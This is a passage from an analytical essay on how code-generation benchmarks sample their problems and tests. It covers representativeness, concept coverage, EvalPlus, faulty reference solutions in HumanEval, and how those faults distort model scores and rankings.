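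CodeEval is more convincing as a purposive sample. Its stated purpose is to find specific strengths and weaknesses, and having at least 20 problems per category allows a rough comparison. GPT-4.1 scored 100% on sorting and slicing but 73.9% on concurrency, which is useful to know regardless of how common concurrency problems are. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* accepts that small, unrepresentative datasets are good enough for some purposes.

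### How often benchmark makers sample at random

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build language-model benchmarks of all kinds. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each one, including how its authors had selected their problems:

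| Method | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the range of tasks and choose strategically within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: select from a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take what is readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define the range of tasks and draw by lot | 17.1% | 7.0% |

About 76 of the 445 benchmarks used some random sampling, and about 31 of those used only random sampling. The share that used convenience sampling is uncertain. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% used it alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which add up to 39.3%, but they later give the total as 27.0%.

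The other figures are also rough. Two experts independently read 46 of the articles, and their answers to the sampling question overlapped by only 38% on average, compared with 68% agreement across all questions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.12, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The experts evidently found it hard to tell from a paper how its authors had sampled.

The review is also a limited guide to code benchmarks. Only 5.7% of the benchmarks it covered, about 25, tested code generation, and Bean and colleagues note that their search misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Random sampling could be more or less common among small hand-written code sets than in the review's sample, although none of the sets described here used it.

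Some of the 17.1% may also be less random than they appear. A researcher who draws 500 entries at random from a convenient dataset has a random sample of that dataset, but not necessarily of anything larger. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Even a random sample of past AIME questions would be a poor guide to how models cope with larger numbers.

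### Objections to drawing at random

Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling. They argue that a small, well-designed set can cost less to run than a larger one and have higher construct validity, meaning that its scores better measure what they are said to measure. Makers of code benchmarks have several good reasons for not following this advice, though most of these reasons can be at least partly answered.

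The most basic reason is that nobody can list all programming problems. But a benchmark maker can list a smaller population and limit the claim to that. EvoCodeBench's sampling frame consists of functions from Python projects on GitHub that were less than six months old, had more than 50 stars (users' bookmarks) and came with unit tests. A random sample from such a list supports a claim about recent, fairly popular, tested Python code. This claim is much narrower than one about programming in general, but it has a statistical basis, which HumanEval does not provide for either claim.

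EvoCodeBench is only partly a random sample. Li and colleagues chose functions at random but also matched the set to the 500 real projects on its share of standalone functions and average number of dependencies, so each function's chance of selection is unknown. The 275 problems also come from only 25 projects, and functions from the same project tend to be alike.

Another objection is that a model may already have seen public code in training, which is why Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand. Drawing only from new projects helps for a while but excludes older code. A benchmark maker could also draw functions at random and pay people to write a new problem of the same kind for each one. This would roughly preserve the proportions of the original list, but it would be slow. At the five hours per task that ClassEval took, 164 problems would need 820 hours.

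Functions in public code also tend to lack the descriptions and tests that a benchmark needs. Li and colleagues dropped functions without working tests and had GPT-4 write the descriptions, 96.7% of which human reviewers judged comparable to ones written by people. Tested functions are probably tidier or easier than untested ones, and if so, the scores will overstate how well models do on public code as a whole.

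Tests can also stop working after the benchmark is finished. In another part of Long Code Arena, which covers repairing failed software builds, 144 problems passed an initial check that they still ran as expected. Six months later only 77 did, often because outside libraries had changed. Survey researchers report how many people didn't answer and who they were. Benchmark makers could likewise report how many problems they lost and what kind they were.

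The last objection is that a small random sample can miss rare but important kinds of problem. If 1% of functions deal with security, a random draw of 164 has a 19% chance (0.99^164) of including none and will usually include only one or two. EvoCodeBench has 120 problems from science and engineering but only one about security, which is too few to judge a model's security work.

Stratified sampling addresses this problem. Li and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to label every function with one of ten domains, so they could have drawn 30 from each, 300 in all, if they had collected enough projects to find 30 security functions. That would have given a usable score for each domain, and weighting the domains by their share of the frame would still have given an overall score. The overall score would have been less precise, though, because science and engineering, the largest domain, would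 have had 30 problems instead of 120.

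## What representativeness means and how it has been checked

Benchmark makers who can't draw their problems at random often call the set representative anyway. The word has several meanings, and a set can fit one well and another badly.

The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller collected examples of the phrase "representative sample" and published four papers about it in 1979 and 1980. According to *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, they found six uses. Some writers used the phrase as a placeholder for a sampling method they described later, and others used it simply as praise. Such praise still appears in machine learning. For example, the datasheet for a 2021 set of questions about time calls the set "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

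The other four uses make a real claim about the problems in a set. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 functions, of which 700 process text, 250 query databases and 50 encrypt data. A model writes 90% of the text functions correctly, 60% of the database functions and 20% of the encryption functions, so its success rate on the company's code is 79%. A tester wants a representative set of 20 functions:

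| Meaning | A set of 20 that fits it | Model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of selective forces | 20 functions drawn by lot, whatever they turn out to be | 79% |
| Proportional representativeness (a miniature of the population) | 14 text, 5 database, 1 encryption | 79% |
| Coverage | At least one of each kind, such as 7 text, 7 database, 6 encryption | 58.5% |
| Typical cases | 20 text functions of ordinary length | 90% |

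All four testers could call their set representative. The random draw gives the right score on average, but any single draw can give the wrong score and has a 35% chance of containing no encryption function.

People have long mixed these meanings. *Sample representation in the social sciences* describes how the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær argued around 1900 that "miniature populations" could stand in for a full count. According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), surveyors in one of his surveys used census figures to set the numbers for each county, which helps make a sample proportional. Enumerators also had to visit rich and poor houses as well as typical middle-class ones, which is closer to coverage.

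Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, define representativeness as the degree to which a sample resembles a population on the properties of interest. It therefore depends on the particular sample and population, and no sampling method guarantees it. In their example, 70% of a list of 10,000 software projects are open source, and the average project has 750,000 lines of code. A researcher draws ten projects at random. They average 747,823 lines, almost the same as the full list, but only four are open source. A random draw of ten has about a 5% chance of including four or fewer open-source projects. A colleague who picks 14 open-source and six closed-source projects by hand matches the 70% exactly.

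Most software researchers also hand-pick their samples. Baltes and Ralph examined 120 papers published in leading outlets between 2014 and 2019 and found 204 sampling steps. Of these, 73% used purposive sampling and about 8% used simple or stratified random sampling.

### Equal quotas

Including the same number of problems of each kind, as MHPP does, guarantees that every kind is covered but gets the proportions wrong unless the kinds are equally common in the target population. In the table above, the score on the near-equal set is 58.5% because encryption makes up 30% of that set but only 5% of the company's code.

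Baltes and Ralph describe equal quotas from groups of unequal size as intentionally non-representative, and they mean this neutrally. In their example, a researcher wants to compare white developers with the rest at a company where 90% of developers are white. Interviewing ten from each group makes the comparison possible, but the average of the 20 answers shouldn't be reported as the company's view.

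They also explain that a survey of 10,000 developers from 100 countries is unlikely to miss a large group entirely, so an experience that only 1% of them report is probably rare. The 1% figure is still unreliable, because the survey may have too many of one group and too few of another. An overall benchmark score has the same problem. A benchmark with good coverage can reveal that a model fails at encryption, but its overall score may be far from the model's success rate in practice.

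### Counting concepts in HumanEval and MBPP

In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) made one of the most detailed checks of coverage. They compiled 38 programming concepts from three coding-practice sites (GeeksforGeeks, LeetCode and HackerEarth) and sorted them into basic, intermediate and advanced. Five postgraduate students in computer science, all with at least three years of experience in Python and competitive programming, then labelled HumanEval's 164 problems and 164 random ones from MBPP. Each assigned every problem the one concept most crucial to solving it, working without the internet or a time limit.

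Five concepts made up 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of the MBPP sample: mathematics, control flow and conditions, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts never appeared, including linked lists, trees, graphs and backtracking (trying options one after another and undoing those that fail).

The annotators also rated difficulty. By majority vote, 84.8% of HumanEval's problems were easy, 14.6% were medium and one problem (0.6%) was hard. In the MBPP sample, 89.6% were easy and none were hard. Yadav and colleagues concluded that the two benchmarks overstate how well models generalize.

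The counts are useful and agree with other researchers' findings that both sets are narrow. The conclusion needs more support, partly because the list of concepts comes from coding-practice sites, which teach people to pass interviews and win contests. The list therefore has separate entries for linked lists and for circular and doubly linked lists, but none for databases, networking or testing. A benchmark without a problem on maximum flow (how much can pass through a network of pipes) has a gap relative to LeetCode, but the annotators had no data on whether it has a gap relative to the work programmers do.

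Giving each problem only one label also leaves out a lot. HumanEval's problem on the nth Fibonacci number could reasonably go under mathematics, recursion or dynamic programming (storing partial results for reuse), but only one of these is counted. A concept can therefore be missing from the labels and still appear in the solutions. For MBPP, the annotators also saw only 164 of the 974 problems. If five problems in the whole set were about trees, a random sample of 164 would miss all of them about 40% of the time.

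The difficulty ratings come from people with contest experience, who probably find more problems easy than an average programmer would. Yadav and colleagues report a "significant consensus" among these annotators, but the agreement figures alone can't show that they shared a clear idea of difficulty. On MBPP, all five agreed on 40.2% of the problems, and four of the five agreed on another 42.1%. If each had called a random 83% of problems easy, all five would have agreed on about 39% and four of the five on about 40%. The ratings were not completely random, however, because random ratings would have produced a majority for "easy" on 96% of problems instead of 89.6%.

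### A benchmark with five problems per concept

Yadav and colleagues wrote a benchmark, also called PythonSaga, to fill the gaps. It has one easy, two medium and two hard problems for each concept. They took the problems from GeeksforGeeks and LeetCode and reworded each as a small story. For instance, a standard exercise about the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter became one about a row of cars at a show.

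The printed list has 38 concepts, which at five problems each would make 190 problems, but PythonSaga has 185, enough for 37 concepts. The 14 missing concepts are also reported as 37.8% of the list, which is 14 out of 37. Probably either one concept on the printed list has no problems of its own, or two were counted as one.

This design has excellent coverage of the list, and the proportions follow from the list alone. Maximum flow has the same weight as functions. The table assumes equal shares for all 38 concepts, and its last column gives the percentage of PythonSaga problems that GPT-4 solved at least once in 20 tries in 2024:

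| Level | Concepts | Share of HumanEval | Share of PythonSaga | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | about 78% | 29% | 42.3% |
| Intermediate | 12 | 20.2% | 32% | 46.6% |
| Advanced | 15 | 1.1% | 39% | 32.8% |

GPT-4's pass@1 on PythonSaga was only 12.4%, far below its HumanEval score. The last column of the table suggests that the concepts HumanEval leaves out are not the main reason, because GPT-4 did badly on PythonSaga's basic problems too. It solved about 40% of the problems in 20 tries with PythonSaga's own mix of levels, and weighting the levels as in HumanEval raises this to only about 43%.

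Yadav and colleagues changed several things at once. PythonSaga's problems are harder than HumanEval's within each concept, their stories are longer, and some ask the program to read input from a user and print the answer. Any of these differences could lower the score. None of the 16 models solved any of the five PythonSaga problems on basic data structures in 20 tries at each, a total of 1,600 failed programs. This is especially odd because basic data structures are one of the five concepts that dominate HumanEval. A fault in the problems or tests seems more likely than a gap in every model's ability.

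### Comparing benchmarks with existing code

Checking a benchmark's proportions requires outside data about the population. *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) took its data from open-source software, using the 50 projects with the most GitHub stars in each of the ten most popular topics on the Python Package Index. EvoCodeBench later used the same 500 projects as its model. In this first count, 26.2% of the projects' functions were standalone and 73.8% depended on other code in the project, with an average of 3.22 dependencies each.

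Li and colleagues then built a benchmark, DevEval, from the same projects. Leaving out trivial functions gave them 590,365 candidates, but only 3,764 of these (0.6%) had tests that ran. Thirteen developers wrote descriptions, labelled the dependencies and dropped unsuitable functions, which left 1,984 dependent functions and 862 standalone ones. Li and colleagues then discarded 156 standalone functions at random, which raised the share of dependent functions from 69.7% to 73.8%.

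DevEval's makers adjusted the set until it matched the 500 projects on this feature. That is a legitimate way to get the proportions right, but the match isn't evidence that the set is representative in other ways. Features they didn't adjust are more informative. DevEval's functions come from projects with an average of 243 files, against 238 in the 500 projects, and 28% of the functions' dependencies are on code in other files, against 30%. These are good matches, though neither feature measures how hard the functions are to write.

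Li and colleagues published a revised version of DevEval in May 2024, in which the standalone share of the 500 projects is now 27%. Most of the paper gives 1,874 as the total number of problems in the benchmark, but one passage gives it as the number of dependent functions alone and adds 706 standalone ones. The paper reports 4,672 dependencies, at 3.41 per dependent function, which implies about 1,370 dependent functions. That is 73% of 1,874, leaving 27% standalone, so 1,874 is almost certainly the total.

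Other real projects have a different mix. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *RealBench*, collected 61 Python projects that appeared on GitHub after December 2024, and report that 44.73% of their functions and methods are standalone. This figure is the plain average of four groups of projects:

| Lines of code in the project | Projects | Standalone |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 14 | 70.59% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 17 | 36.93% |
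| 1,000 to 2,000 | 20 | 45.16% |
| 2,000 or more | 10 | 26.23% |

The plain average gives the smallest projects as much weight as the largest, although the largest have about six times as many functions each. Pooling all the functions lowers the standalone share to about 38%.

Even 38% is well above the 26% or 27% in the DevEval papers. Size is a likely reason. RealBench's largest group averages about 2,400 lines per project, whereas the 500 projects average about 46,000, and a small project has less code for its functions to depend on. Popularity could matter too, since RealBench required only ten stars. Real code therefore has no single standalone share for a benchmark to match. The target share depends on whether the benchmark maker chooses to represent popular libraries, small recent projects or some other population.

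### Reweighting a score

These shares can make a large difference to a score. Suppose model A writes 90% of standalone functions correctly and 40% of dependent ones. On a benchmark like HumanEval, with only standalone functions, it scores 90%. If *s* is the standalone share, its score on any other mix is

*s* × 90% + (1 − *s*) × 40%

With the 26.2% from the 500 projects, this comes to about 53%. The pass rates are invented, but the 37-point drop requires no change in the model.

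The ranking of two models can also change, as it would on CodeEval with a larger share of functions. Suppose model B writes 80% of standalone functions correctly and 50% of dependent ones:

| Mix of problems | Standalone share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like HumanEval | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| RealBench, as reported | 44.7% | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| The 500 projects | 26.2% | 53.1% | 57.9% |

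Model A leads whenever more than half of the functions are standalone. A company choosing between the two models would want to know what share of its own functions are standalone before looking at the scores.

Reweighting works only if the benchmark contains some of each kind of problem. Nobody can reweight a HumanEval score to fit the 500 projects, because HumanEval shows almost nothing about how a model handles dependent functions. Anyone who knows the true proportions can reweight results from a set with equal quotas. Coverage is therefore arguably the better goal for benchmark makers who don't know who will use their scores, as long as they publish results for each kind separately.

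### What one match leaves open

Two benchmarks by Li and colleagues happen to provide a good test of how much matching a feature achieves. In both DevEval and the later EvoCodeBench, 27% of the functions are standalone, and the dependent functions have almost the same average number of dependencies (3.41 and 3.46). Li and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-4 on both, each time giving it the code before and after the missing function. It scored 53.04% on DevEval and a reported 20.73% on EvoCodeBench.

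DeepSeek Coder, an open model, scored 46.32% on DevEval but 19.64% on EvoCodeBench. Chance can't explain a gap this large, and neither can the share of standalone functions, which is the same in both sets. Other differences between the sets may explain it. EvoCodeBench uses newer and less popular projects, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. A language model wrote its descriptions, whereas people wrote DevEval's. It also covers 25 projects instead of 117, so a few difficult ones could pull the score down. Someone who knew only that both sets matched the 500 projects would have expected similar scores.

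Two sets of functions can have the same average number of dependencies and still differ. If every dependent function in one set has three dependencies, and in another set half have one and half have five, the averages are the same, but a model might do much worse on the second set.

A benchmark can also match a population on several features separately and still be unrepresentative. For example, half the functions in a population might be long and dependent, and the other half short and standalone. A benchmark with equal numbers of long standalone functions and short dependent ones would match the population exactly on length and on dependence, but contain neither kind of function found in the population.

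A small benchmark has too few problems to meet what *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* calls the "universal representativeness ideal", which is to match every combination of features. PythonSaga's 38 concepts, three levels of difficulty and the split between standalone and dependent functions already make 228 combinations, more than the number of problems in HumanEval. Image datasets have the same limit. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* cites an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which could handle only one attribute at a time because the groups formed by combining attributes became too small.

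Baltes and Ralph still consider matching a reasonable argument for representativeness. A sample that matches the population on everything researchers can measure is more likely to match it on everything else. The argument is strongest when the measured features affect whether a model succeeds and nobody tuned the sample to match them.

### Code that exists and code that people request

A benchmark that exactly matched the mix of code on GitHub might still poorly represent what people ask a coding assistant to do. Repositories contain finished code that somebody decided to keep. They leave out scripts that are run once and deleted, questions about error messages, and requests to explain a colleague's function. People may also ask for help mainly with the parts of a program they find hard or dull, which are not necessarily the most common parts of the finished code.

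In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of benchmarks with actual requests. They first profiled nine benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP, from the benchmarks' papers and documentation. All nine had Python problems, and only two had problems in any other language. Most of the problems were coding exercises, though CoderEval drew on GitHub projects and ODEX on questions from the help site Stack Overflow. Such profiles depend on how people classify the problems. For example, Siddiq and colleagues list CoderEval as self-contained, while Li and colleagues count 64% of its functions as dependent on other code.

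For the real requests, Siddiq and colleagues started with 3,995 links to ChatGPT conversations that developers had posted on GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News. They kept the 371 in which ChatGPT had produced Python or Java code, and looked for faults in the developers' wording. They had already done the same for 3,566 benchmark prompts:

| Fault | Benchmark prompts | ChatGPT conversations |
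|---|---|---|
| Unclear description | 3.5% | 15.4% |
| Spelling or grammar mistake | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| At least one fault of any kind | 82% | 53% |

The bottom row makes the benchmarks look worse, but most of their faults are in formatting, such as comments in a nonstandard style. Developers were about four times as likely as benchmark writers to write something unclear. Another 14% of the conversations lacked context the task needed. A conversation can include several prompts and so has more chances to contain a fault, which means the real gap is probably somewhat smaller. People also chose which conversations to post, and they may have picked unusually good or funny ones.

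Researchers in 2026 had far better records of real use. Most of them compared it with SWE-bench and its variants, whose problems are already much closer to professional work than HumanEval's. *RealSWE* (2026) examined how much information people give. Among 718 real requests to fix a fault or add a feature, 64.2% contained a statement of the problem and nothing else. Only 2.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that bare:

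| Information included | Benchmark problems | Real requests |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 66.9% | 8.9% |
| Desired behaviour | 73.5% | 5.4% |
| Motivation for the request | 96.1% | 8.9% |

Stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate most for fixing faults, and stating the motivation raised it most for adding features. Models are therefore likely to do worse on ordinary requests than on benchmarks. HumanEval's descriptions usually include worked examples, so they probably also give more detail than real requests do.

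The kinds of task also differ. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compares SWE-bench with 14,603 records of people using coding agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files on their own. Programming made up 100% of the SWE-bench problems but 53.1% of the real traffic. *Trace2Eval* measures such gaps by total variation distance, the share of one set that would have to change category for the two sets to match, which ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The distance here is 0.469, because 46.9% of the SWE-bench problems would have to become something other than programming. By the same measure, a set of only standalone functions is 0.738 away from Li and colleagues' 500 projects.

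*Trace2Eval* also describes a way to select 300 tasks whose mix follows the traffic. Programming makes up 53.2% of the selected tasks, almost exactly its share of the traffic. As with DevEval, the procedure is designed to produce this match, so the match is not evidence that the tasks are representative in features the procedure doesn't consider.

Records of use also differ from one another. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions from software engineers using the programming tools of JetBrains, their employer. They studied only the sessions in which the user sent at least three messages, which were a third of the total. Users asked questions about the code, planned, reviewed, reorganised and ran programs, and often switched between these activities in one session. But long sessions from three public collections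 had markedly different lengths and mixes of tasks. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single pattern is realistic for everyone, and that benchmark makers should name a target use and measure it.

*REAP* (2026) shows how specific such a target can be. It describes a benchmark built from the logs of one production coding assistant. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and requests for new features were the largest categories, and bug fixes made up a smaller share than in benchmarks built from GitHub issues. Most of the code was in Hack, a relative of the web language PHP, because the organisation uses it heavily. The benchmark therefore suits this organisation's needs but is of little use to a team that writes Python.

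Benchmarks built from logs are selective too. In a case study for *REAP*, filters reduced tens of thousands of candidate code changes to a few hundred tasks, and the study used only conversations in which the user sent a single message. Slinko and colleagues had excluded those conversations. Each benchmark could closely match its own records and still omit a large part of what people do with a coding assistant.

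## Unit tests as a sample of possible inputs

A benchmark samples inputs as well as problems. HumanEval's problem 42 asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The function could be given any of infinitely many lists, and HumanEval tests it on three, so a program that passes could still fail on others.

Suppose a wrong program fails on a share *q* of all inputs. If someone drew *t* test inputs at random, the program would pass all of them with probability

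(1 − *q*)^*t*

Eight tests is close to HumanEval's average, and 640 is eighty times as many:

| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Chance of passing 8 tests | Chance of passing 640 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 53% |

A handful of random tests therefore catches most badly wrong programs and misses most of those that fail only occasionally.

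### Why real tests aren't random

The formula assumes a rule for drawing inputs, and *q* depends on that rule. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) includes a program that ChatGPT wrote for problem 58, which asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The program sorts the shared elements correctly, but its last line converts them to a set and back to a list, which can undo the sorting because Python sets are unordered.

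In the standard version of Python, a set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 happens to come out in ascending order, while 8 can come out before 1. The program never fails on lists of numbers from 0 to 7, so *q* is zero for those inputs, but it often fails on lists with larger numbers. In the three HumanEval tests that Liu and colleagues print, no shared element is larger than 4. Another test has lists that share 1, 5 and 653, but that set also comes out in ascending order. Using the list 6, 8, 1 as both inputs exposes the mistake.

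People who write tests usually try inputs that tend to break programs, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists. A program that fails only on the empty list has a tiny *q* under most rules for drawing lists, but a test on the empty list will always catch it. Badly chosen tests can miss more failures than random ones, since ten tests on similar lists may reveal little more than one.

### EvalPlus

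Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus in 2023 to add tests to existing benchmarks. For each HumanEval problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and asked for difficult inputs, which gave them about 30. A program then made about 1,000 more through small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a text. For 83 of the 164 problems, they also wrote explicit rules, such as "the number must be positive", to screen out inputs that the problem doesn't allow. They ran a reference solution on each input to get the expected answer.

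The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, about eighty times the 9.6 that Liu and colleagues count in the original. (Their count is higher than Chen and colleagues' 7.7 because four problems check more than 100 random inputs each.) Scores fell for almost every model. These results from 2023 use one program per problem:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Accepted programs that failed the new tests |
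|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 145 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 120 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 120 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 117 |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 of 56 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that too few tests can put models in the wrong order, because WizardCoder and Phind overtook ChatGPT when tests were added. But WizardCoder's lead was only two problems, and in the paper's other experiment, which used 200 random programs per problem, Phind was ahead of ChatGPT and WizardCoder behind it on both versions of the benchmark.

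Tests that cover few inputs might still favour some models. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that programs that pass the original HumanEval and MBPP tests are more likely to fail the extended tests if a weaker model wrote them. The table above doesn't show this clearly, since about 14% of accepted programs failed the extended tests for GPT-4 and about the same share failed for StarCoder.

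The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues picked a subset averaging 16.1 tests per problem, largely to keep catching the wrong programs that other models had written. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this subset, almost as low as with all 764 tests. Sixteen random tests would catch a program with a *q* of 1% only 15% of the time.

GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its original score, on tests chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution (every path it can take at a decision). Code coverage is therefore weak evidence that tests are adequate. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024) reports that ClassEval's tests run 99.7% of statements and 98.2% of branches on average. But ChatGPT's program for problem 58 has no branches, so any single test runs all of it, including the faulty line, whether or not it exposes the fault.

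Generated tests can also be wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that new tests and filtering cut the estimated rate of wrong programs accepted on CodeContests, a set of contest problems, from 62% to 4%. To make the new tests, the dataset's creators altered existing inputs and kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. Even so, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, some solutions listed as correct fail the tests, partly because some altered inputs violate the problem's constraints.

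### A faulty reference solution

HumanEval's problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The reference solution contains this line, after which it rejects the date:

`if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:`

The author meant to reject days below 1 or above 30 in April, June, September and November. But Python groups "and" before "or", so this line of the reference solution rejects any day above 30 in any month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999.

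Seven months have a 31st, so this line wrongly rejects about 2% of valid dates. Eight valid dates drawn at random would miss the mistake about 86% of the time, and none of HumanEval's own tests caught it.

In the original benchmark, this mistake doesn't lower any model's score, because a correct program and a copy of the faulty one both pass. But if someone uses the reference solution to generate the expected answers for new tests, any test with a 31st will reject every correct program. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2025) criticises extended versions of HumanEval for relying on incorrect original solutions in this way.

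To guard against faulty reference solutions, Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and found faults in 18 of the originals. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled special cases and three were too slow. Some faults survived or appeared later. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) left out one problem from HumanEval+ and one from MBPP+ because their reference solutions failed their own tests in Dong's setup.

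### Wrong programs, right programs and unclear descriptions

Faults in a problem can push a score in either direction:

| Fault | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong program | Too high | Problem 58, where the shared numbers in every test happen to come out in order |
| Tests reject a right program | Too low | A SWE-bench Verified problem whose tests need a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
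| The description is unclear or misleading | Depends on whether the model guesses what the author meant | HumanEval's problem 47, which gives 15 as the median of six numbers whose median is 8 |

Adding tests deals with the first fault but can worsen the effect of unclear descriptions. If a description doesn't cover negative numbers, a new test with a negative number requires whatever the reference solution happens to do.

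Dong's results suggest that this is common. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote two programs for each of 540 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and could see the original tests. Of the 1,020 programs that passed those tests, 110 failed the extended ones. In 68 of those 110 cases, two language models both judged that the problem description didn't determine the answer the tests expected. Counting those 68 programs as correct would raise Haiku's score from 84% to 91%. No person checked the judgements, though, and one of the two judges was the agent that had run the study.

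*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports a contrary result. On 24 HumanEval+ problems, 3% to 12% of recent models' first attempts were wrong, mostly because of ordinary logic errors. Both results could be right. About 70% of the problems in Dong's collection come from MBPP+, whose descriptions are mostly a single sentence, and Dai and colleagues had traced nearly a fifth of strong models' MBPP errors to the problems themselves. HumanEval's descriptions usually include worked examples. The 24 problems also yield only a few failures per model.

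MBPP+ has about 35 times as many tests as MBPP and drops some bad problems. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that MBPP+ kept 399 of the 427 problems in MBPP's checked set. By July 2026 the benchmark was down to 378 problems, according to *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026).

### HumanEvalNext

Koohestani and colleagues revised HumanEval by hand, using a procedure they call BenchFrame. They reviewed every problem, listed and corrected its faults, and had an independent reviewer check the changes. The revision took over 100 hours, and the independent review took another 16. They corrected reference solutions, descriptions and examples, stated the type of every input, and doubled the average number of tests per problem from 8 to 16. Only two problems now have fewer than five tests, down from 34.

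They also made the benchmark harder on purpose. They changed various problems, added more special cases and required programs to enforce limits stated in the description. All ten models they tested scored much lower on the result, HumanEvalNext:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEvalNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nxcode-CQ | 87.2% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 87.2% | 45.7% | 11.0% |
| deepseek-coder | 80.2% | 71.3% | 58.5% |
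| starcoder2 | 77.4% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| Magicoder | 76.8% | 71.3% | 53.7% |
| Artigenz-Coder | 75.6% | 72.6% | 53.7% |
| starchat2 | 73.8% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| codegemma | 60.4% | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| CodeLlama | 50.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% |
| stable-code | 30.7% | 25.6% | 1.8% |

The average score fell by 31 points from HumanEval to HumanEvalNext, but nobody can tell how much of the drop came from correcting faults and how much from harder problems. Nxcode-CQ fell from first place to fourth, and deepseek-coder rose from third to first.

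CodeQwen1.5's sharp drop in score is suspicious. Koohestani and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen HumanEval in training, but that wouldn't easily explain its 45.7% on HumanEval+, where a correct memorized solution should still pass. A difference in how they ran the model seems at least as likely. Several of the HumanEval scores, such as deepseek-coder's 80.22%, can't come from one try at each of 164 problems, while all the HumanEvalNext scores can.

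A lower score also doesn't prove that a benchmark is better. Koohestani and colleagues had a language model, o3-mini, revise HumanEval, and two reviewers slightly preferred its revision to the human one. The ten models scored another 17 points lower on it, on average. Harder problems or new faults could have caused this drop, and the reviewers did find reference solutions that relied on unintended assumptions.

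### Ceilings below 100%

If no correct program can pass a share *f* of the problems, a model that writes perfect code can score at most 1 − *f*. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a share *a* of the sound problems, and the tests accept a wrong program with probability *w*. If it fails all the faulty problems, its expected score is

(1 − *f*) × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *w*]

If *f* = 3% and *w* = 10%, a model with an *a* of 30% scores 35.9%, which is too high because the model writes many wrong programs and the tests accept some of them. A model with an *a* of 98% scores 95.3%, which is too low because it writes few wrong programs for the tests to accept but still fails the faulty problems. Tests that reject correct programs therefore become the bigger concern as models improve.

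Faulty problems can also determine how the leading models rank. If four of HumanEval's 164 problems rejected correct programs, a model that solved all 160 sound problems but failed the four faulty ones would score 97.6%. A model that solved only 158 sound problems but happened to pass the tests on three faulty ones would score 98.2% and rank higher. The same four problems could hardly affect a comparison between models that score 30% and 50%, which are 33 problems apart. Chance error from the choice of problems makes small gaps even harder to interpret.

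SciCode, a set of research problems written by scientists, shows how low a ceiling can be. Each problem consists of several programming steps. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, checked its test problems by redoing the science, and found 192 faults that reject correct solutions, affecting 155 of 287 steps. Many tests required a convention, such as a choice of sign, that the description had left open. Correcting the faults raised the scores of all twelve models they tested, including these:

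| Model | Steps solved, original | Steps solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% |
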